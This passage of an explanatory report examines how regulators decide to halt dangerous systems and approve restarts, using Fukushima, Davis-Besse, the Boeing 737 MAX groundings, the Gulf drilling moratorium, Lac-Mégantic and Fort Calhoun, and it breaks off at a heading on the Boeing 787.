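A failed regulator is harder to deal with when the dangerous machine never leaves the country. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its report, published in July 2012, called the accident man-made and the result of "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and knew less about the plants than the companies did.

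The commission supported this conclusion with examples in which regulators had recognised a danger and failed to act:

- **Flooding:** From 2006, the agency and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all its electricity. The agency did not make the company protect the plant.
- **Loss of power:** In the early 1990s, a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout. It asked the power companies to help explain why they did not need to.
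- **Earthquakes:** New guidelines in 2006 required companies to check and strengthen old reactors. TEPCO put off finishing the work at Fukushima Daiichi until 2016, and the agency let the delay continue.

These are examples of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The commission's explanation was more controversial than its evidence. In the English version of the report, Kurokawa blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority, which he considered part of Japanese culture. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excused the individuals who had made the decisions. If culture was the main cause, a new regulator staffed by the same people would probably repeat the failure, but changing the regulator's powers and incentives could help if the problem was institutional.

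In September 2012, Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is legally independent and sits under the environment ministry. The new law also let the authority apply new standards to existing reactors, a power its predecessors had lacked. The authority has since shown that it can refuse the industry, both in its order against TEPCO at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and in November 2024, when it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

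### How Japan's reactors came to a stop

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 none was running. The shutdown came from a series of separate decisions, only some of which were legally binding, and no regulator had ordered it.

| Date | What happened | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Eleven reactors shut down during the earthquake | Automatic, though three at Fukushima Daiichi later melted down because even a stopped reactor needs cooling |
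| May 2011 | Chubu Electric shut the Hamaoka plant, in an area where scientists expected a major earthquake | Request from the prime minister, Naoto Kan |
| 2011–12 | The other reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections and did not restart | The inspections were a legal duty, but the delay came from ministers' demand for new safety tests and from local refusals |
| July 2012 | Two reactors at Ohi restarted | Political decision by ministers, with local consent |
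| From July 2013 | Reactors had to meet the new authority's standards before restarting | Legal requirement |
| March 2016 | A reactor at Takahama stopped | Court injunction, which a higher court overturned a year later |
| March 2020 | A reactor at Sendai stopped because its owner had not finished a backup control centre for use after a terrorist attack | Legal deadline |

Japanese reactors had to stop for routine inspections about every 13 months, so nobody needed to order a working reactor to shut down. Governors and mayors only had to withhold their consent to a restart. Their consent was a matter of agreements and custom rather than a requirement of the law on reactors, but power companies were unwilling to restart without it.

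In effect, Japan halted its reactors because both robustness and oversight had failed. The accident had cast doubt on how well the plants could withstand a tsunami, and few people trusted the regulators who said the remaining plants were safe. But the halt came with no condition for restarting the reactors. The ministers' safety tests assessed how far a reactor could go beyond its design before its fuel was damaged, and the discredited agency reviewed the results. The power companies did not learn what the new regulator would require until July 2013, more than two years after the accident. After the two Ohi reactors stopped again that September, Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

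The halt also did harm. The country burned more imported fuel, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. This suggests that the long wait for a clear standard led to deaths, though it does not settle whether halting was right, because the comparison leaves out any accidents that the halt prevented.

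### Who can act when the regulator has failed?

A foreign regulator can act only where the dangerous system enters its territory. The EU can refuse an airliner from Suriname, because the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, obliges countries to accept one another's certificates only when these meet minimum standards. But the EU cannot stop the same aircraft from flying within Suriname, so the passengers who use a banned airline most are protected only if the ban persuades their own government to act. Outsiders have even less leverage over nuclear power. The IAEA can send experts to a plant and publish advice, but it cannot close the plant.

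Within the country, courts, local governments and national politicians can take over some of the regulator's job, but each has a different weakness. A court can stop a running reactor, but someone has to sue first, and judges have no engineering staff of their own. Japan's governors could keep a reactor shut but had no legal power to stop one that was running. A prime minister can act quickly but may restart a plant for political reasons.

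What such a substitute needs depends on how the regulator failed. Suriname's authority had recorded the faults, and Japan's agency knew about the tsunami risk, but both countries lacked someone with the power and the will to act on the information. Algeria's authority misjudged its own airline. A substitute for a regulator like that also needs its own inspectors, or it will repeat the mistake. The EU has its own inspectors and the power to ban, but only for flights that reach Europe. When Kan asked Chubu Electric to close Hamaoka, he had neither his own inspectors nor the legal power to order the shutdown. The company agreed three days later.

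## Who orders a stop, and on how much evidence

The FAA and the NRC have the legal power to order a stop, which Japan's prime minister lacked in 2011. Each can halt an operation on evidence well short of proof and hold the hearing afterwards. Yet in 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running even though NRC staff thought the reactor was probably cracked, and in 2018 the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after forecasting more crashes.

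### What the law asks for

Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), the FAA may issue an emergency order "with or without notice" when its head "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and requires immediate action. The agency must also immediately begin a formal proceeding about the emergency. The statute does not specify how much evidence the head of the agency needs to form this opinion.

The NRC's power has more conditions. Under 10 CFR 2.202, *Orders*, the agency may suspend a licence for a violation or for "potentially hazardous conditions". It can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The operator can object that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence, but the reactor stays shut while a presiding officer considers the objection. Even if the officer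 agrees with the operator, the order remains in force until the Commission reviews that decision.

The NRC can close a reactor on adequate evidence. Its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) cites a ruling that defines this as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)", so the NRC does not have to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The operator must present its evidence first, but the NRC's staff must persuade the officer, who generally rules within 15 days.

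### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the steel tubes in the reactor lids that hold the control rods. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

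Ten of the 12 reactors met the deadline, and the NRC gave one other reactor 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

The NRC had good reason to refuse. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), a report by the agency's Inspector General, records that all six other operating reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and three had the more dangerous kind that runs around the nozzle. Someone who had no idea how common cracks were before seeing them in six reactors out of six should put the chance of finding them in the seventh at 7 in 8. FirstEnergy itself estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking.

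The plant's technical specifications allowed no such leak and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding one. But nobody had found one, because nobody could look properly while the reactor was running. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, called this a Catch-22.

On 21 November, the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order. The draft stated that the official responsible for reactors lacked reasonable assurance of safety without an inspection. About six days later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it 7°F cooler until then, and have a dedicated operator ready to start emergency cooling.

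Between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer on 28 November and voted twice. The manager in charge first asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three people chose the order. The manager then asked whether they thought a nozzle would fail, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. They all thought it unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

Changing the question shifted the burden of proof. In the draft order, the NRC said it could not be sure the reactor was safe, while the second vote was on whether its staff expected an accident. A person can reasonably be unsure that a reactor is safe and still think it will probably survive the next 11 weeks.

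FirstEnergy shut the reactor on 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about 5 inches long and 6 inches deep in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick remained there, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had started to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

### The NRC's estimate of the risk

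The NRC's staff had put the chance that a nozzle would fail and release cooling water at 1 in 50 a year. They put the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the extra risk:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year

The estimated increase roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of core damage. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a reactor, so staff borrowed its guidance on licence changes, under which it would generally refuse any change that raised the risk of core damage by more than 0.00001 a year. The estimate was more than five times that limit. The NRC put the added risk over the seven weeks after the deadline at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its guidance on relaxing technical specifications. Officials told GAO that the extra risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

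Even so, an estimated rate of 0.000054 a year is far below the rate that would justify a halt on cost alone in the earlier example of a $100 billion accident. The better argument for stopping was that the estimate was unreliable. GAO's consultants found that it left out corrosion of the lid and gave no range of uncertainty, which they thought would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value. One NRC official who wanted the shutdown similarly said there was too little data to show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough.

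FirstEnergy's promises did little to reduce the risk either. One official called them "window dressing", since running the reactor slightly cooler for a few weeks would barely slow a crack. The staff thought the dedicated operator would help, but then learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

### Proof and cost at Davis-Besse

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally come to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before shutting a plant. The law required much less, and the agency's own lawyers had no objection to the draft order. A senior official explained that lawsuits were so burdensome that the agency tried to make sure it would win them. That worry was misplaced, because the head of FirstEnergy's nuclear company had already told the NRC that he would shut the reactor voluntarily if the agency's staff remained unconvinced,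 so a telephone call would have been enough.

The deadline also weakened the NRC's position. Its staff had picked 31 December because it gave companies five months to arrange inspections, and no calculation showed that the danger increased on that date. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be less safe in the first week of January, the staff had no good answer and ended up defending the date instead of the need to inspect.

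The Inspector General also found that the delay was "driven in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) argued that the staff had considered cost only after agreeing that there was no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge their decision by corrosion they did not know about. He accepted only that they should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises.

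The evidence shows that the NRC discussed cost, but not that cost decided the matter. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to confirm or refute the charge. There were no minutes or attendance list for the 28 November meeting, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy the reasons for its decision.

Meserve was right about the cracks. His point about hindsight is weaker, because an internal NRC memo had warned in 1994 that leaking nozzles could corrode a reactor lid, and inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors without realising what it meant. The plant's good ratings had also led the NRC to inspect it less and ask fewer questions. The company told the agency some things that were untrue, and a jury later convicted a former Davis-Besse employee of making false statements to the NRC.

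The hole had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same damage. The delay exposed people near the plant for several more weeks to a risk larger than anyone had calculated.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which can push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly.

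The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and FAA specialists did not fully understand the change. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. As a result, the plane's pilot manuals did not mention MCAS.

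On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In December, its engineers estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, roughly one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a congressional committee released it.

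The forecast of fifteen crashes covered thousands of aircraft over several decades. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one every 29 million flight hours. At that rate, the European formula for repair deadlines would allow about 4,300 hours, or 17 months, for a fix, and Boeing expected to finish sooner. By the usual calculations for aircraft defects, the FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft was ordinary.

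The crash record suggested a much higher rate. Airlines had been flying the MAX for only 17 months and had received just over 200 aircraft, so the type had probably flown less than a million hours. A rate of one crash per million hours would allow only 150 hours, about three weeks. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but the FAA's much lower figure depended on pilots nearly always recognising the fault and switching the system off. The Lion Air crew had not done so, and nobody had yet shown that the new instructions would work.

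### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, as the instructions required, but could not move the tail surface back by hand at the speed they were flying.

| Date | Other regulators | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia ground the MAX | Tells other regulators that it is still airworthy |
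| 12 March | The EU, the UK, Australia and Singapore follow | Finds "no basis" for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada follows | Grounds the MAX a few hours after Canada |

The EU's regulator and at least 42 countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) attributed the agency's decision to evidence from the crash site and improved satellite data. Canada had cited the same satellite data that morning, according to Air Transport World's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*.

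The FAA used its emergency power to issue the *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) while it was still far from certain about the cause. The law already allowed it to act on a possibility. According to GeekWire, the FAA wrote in the order that the similarities justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause".

The two crashes were themselves data about the MAX's safety, though the FAA defended itself by saying that it followed data and that none linked the crashes until 13 March. Assuming one fatal crash per 3 million flights for modern airliners and half a million flights by the MAX, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about 1 in 80 if the MAX were as safe as the others. Bad luck was possible, but a poor explanation for the loss of two nearly new aircraft of the same type soon after take-off within five months. Other regulators had less reason to defend the MAX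 than the FAA, which had led its certification.

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months in the United States. FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) ended the grounding only when an airworthiness directive setting the conditions for return took its place. Boeing's new software compared two sensors, activated only once each time the nose rose too high, and could not overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to install a warning for when the sensors disagreed, adopt new crew procedures and separate some wiring that did not meet the FAA's standards. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that each aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers. Pilots had to complete new training, and the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft.

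### Faster groundings in 2024 and 2025

The FAA has moved much faster since then.

| | 737 MAX | 737-9 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accident | Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | Panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, 5 January 2024 | Engine came off a UPS cargo aircraft at take-off, 4 November 2025 |
| Deaths | 189 | 0 | 15 |
| FAA halt | 13 March 2019 | 6 January 2024 | 8 November 2025 |
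| Time taken | 135 days | 1 day | 4 days |

The number of deaths does not explain the difference, since the quickest halt followed an accident in which nobody died. The two later accidents both involved damage that anyone could see. Nobody needed satellite data to know that a panel had come off the side of a 737-9, or that an engine and the structure holding it had come off an MD-11. With the MAX, the fault was in software and a sensor, and people could argue for months about whether the pilots should have coped.

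The kind of order mattered too. In both later cases, the FAA used emergency airworthiness directives that prohibited flight until someone had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults. In effect, the airlines had to show that each aircraft was safe, and the FAA did not have to show that any particular one was dangerous or know exactly what had gone wrong. This was fairly simple for the 737-9. The FAA approved an inspection method on 24 January 2024, and the 171 affected aircraft began returning to service within days.

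Stopping the MD-11 was also relatively cheap. It made up about 9% of UPS's fleet and 4% of FedEx's, and neither used it to carry passengers. Both companies stopped flying it on Boeing's advice the day before the FAA's directive. The memory of 2019 probably also made everyone act faster, though three cases are too few to show how much.

A quick halt can follow years of missed warnings. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the part that attached the UPS MD-11's engine to its wing. In 2011, Boeing had told operators about bearing failures in the same place on three other aircraft, but had judged that they did not threaten safety. The UPS aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, and a detailed inspection of the part was not due until about 29,000.

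UPS, one of the two main operators affected by the halt, announced in January 2026 that it had retired all its MD-11s rather than wait for a repair. FedEx, the other, kept its aircraft and planned to return them to service that year, once the FAA approved the inspections and repairs.

### The Gulf drilling moratorium of 2010

A regulator can also stop too much. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. In late May, the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling for six months in water more than 500 feet deep, which idled 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, challenged the order in court.

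Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He found that the government had not explained how the failure of one rig showed that all the others were dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The government had not justified the 500-foot line either. It had also wrongly implied in its report that outside engineers who had reviewed the report supported the moratorium, when several of them said publicly that they did not.

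Salazar issued a new moratorium on 12 July. It covered most of the same rigs, but he defined it by their type of equipment rather than water depth, and he gave fuller reasons. He questioned whether blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, were reliable enough, and whether companies could contain another deep spill. Much of the clean-up equipment was already in use on the first spill. He lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, for companies that met new safety rules. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his ruling, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the ruling had not prohibited a new moratorium.

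Regulators do ground every aircraft of a type after one crash if the others may have the same fault, which answers the judge's question about aeroplanes. The government therefore needed to show what the rigs had in common, and it could have made a reasonable case. The rigs depended on similar blowout preventers, and several oil companies had nearly identical spill response plans, some of which discussed protecting walruses, although none live in the Gulf. The rigs also had the same regulator, the Minerals Management Service, which both collected oil revenue and enforced safety. Its inspectors had checked most of the rigs after the explosion and found only minor violations, but this was weak evidence of safety because the agency had also approved the Deepwater Horizon's plans. Robustness and oversight were both in doubt, and the government did not properly explain either problem in its first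 order.

The government estimated that the moratorium temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and reduced spending by about $1.8 billion. The spill cost BP, which owned the well, more than $60 billion. On those figures, the halt was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of another equally bad spill by at least 3 percentage points. Companies had drilled thousands of deepwater wells with one such disaster, which suggests that the chance of another in the next few dozen wells was nearer 1%. The moratorium therefore made economic sense only if the record understated the risk, or if a second spill would have been much worse while crews were still fighting the first.

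### False alarms and missed stops

Even with a simple stop, people may fail to use it when it's needed or use it when it isn't, as Perez shows with the red button on an escalator. In February 2026, passengers walked past a man trapped in an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. But pressing it for no reason can make other passengers fall.

The earlier comparison of expected loss with the cost of halting also shows how sure a regulator should be before it acts. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, M the loss from a missed stop and F the loss from a false alarm. Stopping is better if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

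p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a needless stop and a missed stop are equally bad, the regulator should stop the system when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a needless one, a 1% chance of danger is enough. This is a good reason for the law to accept less than a preponderance of the evidence in an emergency. Requiring absolute proof would make sense only if a missed stop did almost no harm compared with a needless one.

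The people a false alarm would harm usually know who they are. FirstEnergy could tell the NRC what an early shutdown would cost, and Hornbeck could sue. The passengers on the Ethiopian flight did not know in December 2018 that they had a stake in the FAA's decision, and they had no way to challenge it. If a halt prevents an accident, nobody can identify the people it saved.

This gives regulators a reason to wait too long before a disaster and to stop too much after one. GAO found that in 28 years the NRC had issued only one enforcement order to shut an operating reactor, at Peach Bottom. The Interior Department idled 33 rigs within six weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Making the company at fault compensate the others would reduce one of these pressures, and BP did set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost their jobs. But a regulator cannot know in advance that there will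 be someone who can be made to pay.

Operators also suffer when a system isn't stopped in time, which should make them more willing to accept a halt than they often are. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by late 2002 FirstEnergy expected to spend $115 million on recovery work and a new reactor lid. The reactor did not restart until March 2004. Shutting down earlier, in December, would not have avoided that expense, but stopping a few years before to investigate the leaks might have.

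### Would triggers set in advance help?

Both agencies had numbers that could have served as triggers for a stop. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was above its own limits for licence changes, and the FAA had a forecast of 15 crashes. Neither agency was required to act on its number, so officials could treat the NRC's limits as guidance and the FAA's forecast as one input to a discussion.

A missing inspection would have been a better trigger for a shutdown at Davis-Besse. The NRC could have ruled in August that any reactor of a type with widespread cracking must shut by a certain date unless its owner had inspected it. The August bulletin came close, but it only asked for inspections and invited companies to argue for more time. A binding rule would also have forced the NRC to defend its deadline in August, when nobody was threatening to miss it. The directives for the 737-9 and the MD-11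 worked this way, although the FAA wrote them after the accidents.

A similar rule for the MAX might have required the FAA to ground a new type after a fatal crash if a single faulty sensor could cause another crash, until the manufacturer corrected the design. That rule would have grounded the MAX in November 2018. It might also have grounded some aircraft whose pilots could have managed the fault, so the FAA would have had to decide how many unnecessary groundings it would accept.

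GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and the agency replied that its existing guidance was enough. Its reluctance is partly understandable, because no list of triggers can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. NRC staff said that corrosion of the reactor lid was "not on the radar screen" in 2001, so they probably wouldn't have written a trigger for it. But if a rule had required an inspection for cracks, inspectors would still have found the hole.

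## Stopping safely and earning a restart

Ordering a stop is only the first step, because some machines stay dangerous after they stop. A reactor crew can end the chain reaction in seconds by inserting the control rods, but the radioactive fragments left by split uranium atoms keep giving off heat for years as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat, so operators have to keep removing it.

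### Why a stopped reactor can still melt

The table gives approximate figures for a reactor that has run at full power for a long time. The last two columns apply them to a reactor with a full heat output of 2,400 megawatts, about the same as Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water it could boil away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 6–7% | 160 megawatts | 250 tonnes an hour |
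| One hour | 1.5% | 36 megawatts | 57 tonnes an hour |
| One day | 0.5% | 12 megawatts | 19 tonnes an hour |

Decay heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After a week, it is still 0.2% or 0.3% of full power.

Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as designed, and diesel generators started when the plant lost its outside power supply. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The fuel was still producing heat at about 1.5% of full power. Some cooling systems ran for a while without the generators, but the fuel began to melt in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings. One was Unit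 4, which was closed for maintenance and had no fuel in its reactor. Hydrogen had reached it from Unit 3 through shared pipes.

Stopping the reactors was still right, since at full power they would have produced more than 60 times as much heat. But the stopped reactors were not in a safe state. A safe state for a reactor is normally cold shutdown, in which pumps keep the cooling water below its boiling point. The Japanese government did not announce that the damaged reactors had reached a comparable condition until December.

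Nuclear fuel needs cooling even after workers take it out of the reactor. In June 2011, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had been shut for two months when a fire in its electrical equipment stopped the cooling of its spent-fuel pool for about 90 minutes. The pool warmed by only 3°F, according to the NRC, so the staff had plenty of time. In 2016, the owner closed the plant permanently and asked the NRC to release it from its remaining safety commitments. The NRC replied in its *Response to Request to Close Remaining Confirmatory Action Letter Commitments* (2016) that it first needed to know how the company would handle accidents in the pool.

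### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

Even a train, which seems much easier to stop safely than a reactor, can be parked without enough hand brakes to hold it. On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver for the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running because its engine supplied the pressure for the locomotives' air brakes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that holding the train with hand brakes alone would have taken between 17 and 26 of them. The driver tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes were enough.

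After he left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters switched off its engine and put the fire out. The railway sent a track foreman who had no experience operating locomotives. With the engine off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, about 11 kilometres away. It derailed in the town centre at about 100 kilometres an hour, and the burning oil killed 47 people.

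Switching off the burning engine, normally the safe thing to do, removed the one thing holding the train, and nobody at the scene knew that. The Transportation Safety Board also found that the railway had a weak safety culture and that the regulator, Transport Canada, had not audited it often or thoroughly enough. Oversight had failed at both the company and the regulator, and a parked train with too few brakes had little robustness.

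Within three weeks, Transport Canada prohibited railways from leaving loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main line, and required at least two crew members on trains carrying them. In October 2014, it set minimum numbers of hand brakes based on the train's weight and the slope, and required another means of holding the train in case the brakes failed. These rules dealt mainly with unattended trains. In February 2019, a grain train stopped on a steep slope near Field, British Columbia, held only by its air brakes. About three hours later it ran away, killing the three crew members on board. Transport Canada then ordered railways to set hand brakes after an emergency stop on a mountain slope, even with a crew present.

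### Naming the safe state, and who maintains it

A stop rule should therefore specify the safe state, which equipment has to keep working afterwards, and who is responsible for that equipment. If the safe state depends on something a stranger might reasonably switch off, such as a locomotive's engine, the rule should require a backup.

The order of the steps in a shutdown can matter too. Perez distinguishes simple stops, such as the button on an escalator, from the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Order may also matter when someone halts an AI agent halfway through a task. The EU's AI Act requires that certain systems be able to stop "in a safe state" but does not settle what that means.

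Someone also has to pay for a stopped system, which earns nothing but may still need staff, power and repairs. Its operator may go out of business, as the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic railway did when it filed for bankruptcy a month after the derailment. American reactor owners must set money aside for dismantling their plants, but the fund may still be too small when a plant closes early. World Nuclear News' *Fort Calhoun closure confirmed* reported that the plant's owner had about $388 million available towards an estimated cost of $1.2 billion, and planned to add to the fund each year. A rule for a dangerous system should name who takes over if the operator cannot continue.

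### How the NRC decides on a restart

Once a reactor is safely cold, its operator can start working towards a restart. If the NRC has serious doubts about the operator as well as the equipment, it can use the process in its *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023). Any plant in Column 5 comes under this process. For other plants that are shut with serious problems, officials consider how much the operator still has to find out. An operator that understands what went wrong and has a sensible plan may stay under normal supervision, while one that keeps discovering new problems probably should not.

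The NRC first sets up an oversight panel. A senior manager from the regional office normally chairs it, a manager from headquarters is vice-chair, and the plant's senior resident inspector is a member. At least one person from headquarters must take part in any decision, which is a useful precaution because the regional office may have spent years overlooking the problems the panel now has to judge.

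The panel then writes a restart checklist. It includes any problem rated White or worse, even one unrelated to the shutdown, and any failure by managers to stop an earlier problem from coming back. It also includes anything that leaves the NRC without assurance that the operator "can or will" run the plant safely. The operator must fix each problem and find its root cause. It must also hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC checks their work and may do its own assessment. The panel can let some repairs wait until after restart, but must record why.

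When the operator says an item is finished, inspectors verify it. A team then inspects the plant's readiness, and the NRC holds a public meeting nearby. The panel makes a written recommendation to the head of the regional office, who decides with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the Commission ordered the shutdown, it may have to approve the restart itself.

The panel normally stays in place for three to six months after restart. It can recommend a return to normal supervision only if the plant has run safely, its performance is improving and it has an effective long-term plan. Even then, the NRC can carry out extra inspections. Its *Inspection Manual Chapter 0305* (2026) allows up to 200 extra hours over two years for plants that have left Column 4, and Chapter 0350 provides for similar treatment.

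The NRC also tells inspectors at the company's other plants to watch for neglected equipment, in case the company is taking money from those plants to repair the one that is shut.

### Fort Calhoun, 2011 to 2016

Fort Calhoun went through this process after a flood and a fire, although it had already shut down for another reason.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | The NRC rates the plant's poor flood procedures Yellow |
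| April 2011 | The owner, Omaha Public Power District, shuts the reactor for refuelling |
| June 2011 | The Missouri River floods the site, and a fire cuts power to much of the safety equipment |
| December 2011 | The NRC places the plant under Chapter 0350 |
| June 2012 | The NRC issues a restart checklist |
| August 2012 | Exelon, a much larger nuclear company, takes over daily operation |
| December 2013 | The NRC allows the reactor to restart |
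| March 2015 | The plant returns to normal supervision |
| October 2016 | The reactor closes for good |

The first repairs were to the plant's flood protection. Its safety case required it to withstand a river level of 1,014 feet above sea level, but its procedures and barriers could not guarantee that it would. Omaha Public Power District's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station* (2013) describes new barriers, rewritten procedures and a plan for supplying fuel to the emergency generators during a long flood.

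The fire, which the NRC rated Red, began in a replacement circuit breaker that workers had modified to fit the old equipment. Poor alignment and hardened grease made its connections overheat. Soot and smoke spread past a barrier and disabled part of the second, supposedly independent, electrical system. The company therefore had to fix the connections and explain why its engineers had missed the danger when they approved the new breakers.

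The list grew during the shutdown. In February 2013, the NRC added problems with the structures inside the reactor's containment building and with the places where electrical cables passed through its wall. Inspectors also found that some safety equipment was unprotected against debris thrown by a tornado, and other equipment against a burst high-pressure pipe. The company corrected both gaps in protection before restart. None of these faults had caused the shutdown, but a plant with weak oversight can be expected to have faults beyond those that first draw attention.

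The company also had to change how it managed the plant. In 2012, outside assessors surveyed 882 people who worked there and found weaknesses including a lack of trust in senior managers. Staff could take safety concerns to a confidential adviser, but they did not trust the adviser to keep their concerns secret, partly because the adviser's father was a supervisor at the plant. Exelon replaced the adviser and brought in many of its own managers.

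NRC's *Fort Calhoun* (2013) records what a large team of inspectors found between January and June that year. They had to drop 36% of their planned inspection because the company was not ready. They refused to close the checklist item on the fire because the company had not adequately explained one of its causes. But they closed the item on the safety culture assessment, even though they wrote that it was too soon to tell whether the company's actions had improved the culture. They had some good signs, including staff who said they had more confidence in their managers. Closing the item may have meant only that the assessment was sound and the plan sensible, but that would still be weaker evidence than they demanded about the fire.

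The NRC spent more than 23,000 hours on inspections and reviewed over 450 action items before allowing the restart (NRC, 2013). Its inspectors watched the restart around the clock. Industrial Info Resources' *Fort Calhoun Nuclear Station Gets Green Light from Federal Regulators to Restart* reported that the owner spent $177 million on the recovery.

The reactor ran for less than three years afterwards. The owner's board voted in June 2016 to close it because it could not compete with cheaper electricity. By then, the company had still not completed eight of the improvements it had promised at restart. NRC's *Closure of Confirmatory Action Letter Commitments* (2017) shows that these included checking the strength of structures inside the containment building and defining exactly what the plant's design required. The NRC released the company from most of this work because the reactor no longer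 contained fuel, and kept only the commitments that mattered for the spent-fuel pool. Nobody can therefore know whether the company would have finished the work, or whether its improved management would have lasted.

### The Boeing 787's return in 2013

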